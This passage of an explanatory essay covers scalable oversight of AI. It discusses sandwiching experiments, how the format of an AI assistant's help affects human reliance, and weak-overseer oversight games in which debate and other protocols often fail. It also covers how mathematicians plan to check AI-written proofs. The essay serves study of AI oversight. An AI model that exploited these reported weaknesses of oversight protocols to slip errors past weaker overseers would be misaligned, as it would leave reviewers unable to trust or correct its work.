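You can't test a method of oversight on problems that nobody can judge. *Sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, instead uses problems that experts can judge and non-experts can't. The name refers to the AI system's ability, which falls between that of the two groups.

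1. Non-experts answer the questions on their own.
2. Non-experts answer with the AI system and the method being tested.
3. Experts, who didn't help, supply the correct answers.

Suppose non-experts get 40% right alone and 70% with help, while experts get 90%. The method has closed 30 points of a 50-point gap, or 60% of it. Researchers should also test the AI system alone. If it scores 75%, the non-experts would have scored higher by copying its answers.

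In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simple version in which people chatted with an unreliable model while answering exam and reading questions. People with the model's help did better than the model alone or people alone. Khan's debates were similar, with judges who hadn't read the story as the non-experts.

Newer studies show that the kind of help people get matters a lot. In 2025, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check factual claims with an AI assistant. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much and missed more of its mistakes. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence. Salman Rahman and colleagues had people with strong opinions judge claims about Covid-19. Those who saw two AI systems debate were about ten points more accurate than those who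 got advice from one.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT studied what happens when an overseer is much weaker than the system it oversees. They had language models play four oversight games and rated their skill the way chess players are rated. When the overseer was rated 400 points lower, a gap at which the stronger chess player would score about 91%, it succeeded 52% of the time in debate but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. Even debate failed too often to be a good way to certify anything important.

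None of these tests covers months of research, which Bowkis and colleagues still listed as future work in 2026. They suggest giving non-experts problems that researchers solved after the AI model's training ended, then varying how the people and agents work together. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another tries to find them. Kirgis's test with the two NeurIPS questions nearly provided the first half of a sandwiching experiment. It had expert verdicts and AI reviews of the same papers, but nobody gave the AI reviews to non-experts to see whether they would reach the experts' verdicts.

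Sandwiching can also make a method look better than it is, because somebody already knows the answers to the test questions and the method may fail on questions where nobody does. But a method that can't help a non-expert match today's experts is unlikely to help those experts judge work that is beyond them.

### Who will do the checking?

All these methods leave some judgements to people, and AI systems are producing work faster than people can judge it. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* says AI systems solved hundreds of long-standing problems in the autumn of 2026, leaving thousands of pages of proofs to go through. The Leiden Declaration, which hundreds of mathematicians signed, warns that plausible but wrong proofs are putting growing pressure on reviewers, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration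 against unchecked AI use*.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October 2026 to discuss this problem. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement ordinary mathematical practice, and that subject experts guide how reusable formal libraries are built and maintained. Experts would then spend their time on definitions and statements that thousands of later proofs will use, as the sampling calculation suggests they should.

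Mathlib already works this way. According to Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, experts in the relevant mathematics and experts in Lean both review its code, so that users can trust its definitions. But Mathlib covers only part of mathematics. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026), Kevin Buzzard warned that AI systems could fill the gaps with wrong definitions. According to Alonso's *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (2026), Buzzard and six other leading figures in the Lean community argued in October that a poor formalization is worse than none. They would rather discard bad AI-written code and start again, with AI help, than clean it up.

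Under the summit's proposals, authors should also understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for them, whatever a proof checker or an AI referee concludes. Alpöge's proof would not yet meet this standard as a paper, because he doesn't understand all of it. Turning such a proof into readable mathematics would count as an important contribution under the proposals, whereas departments have traditionally given most of the credit to whoever proved the theorem first.

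Another of its main recommendations is that universities and funders prioritise training, funding and empowering students and early-career mathematicians. This matters for oversight because experts learn which steps to distrust partly by getting such steps wrong themselves. If agents take over the problems that used to train doctoral students, fewer people may be able to tell a sound definition from a subtly bad one in twenty years. The summit also recommends keeping ways to contribute to mathematics that don't depend on AI tools, which might help preserve that training. Nobody yet knows how much of it a student needs.

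Departments will also have trouble telling which students have learned to judge. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) say that language models can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, so one can no longer learn much about a person from their list of papers. They propose relying more on talks, discussions and oral exams. At the Stanford symposium, Terence Tao suggested a similar test for AI-assisted proofs: "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions."
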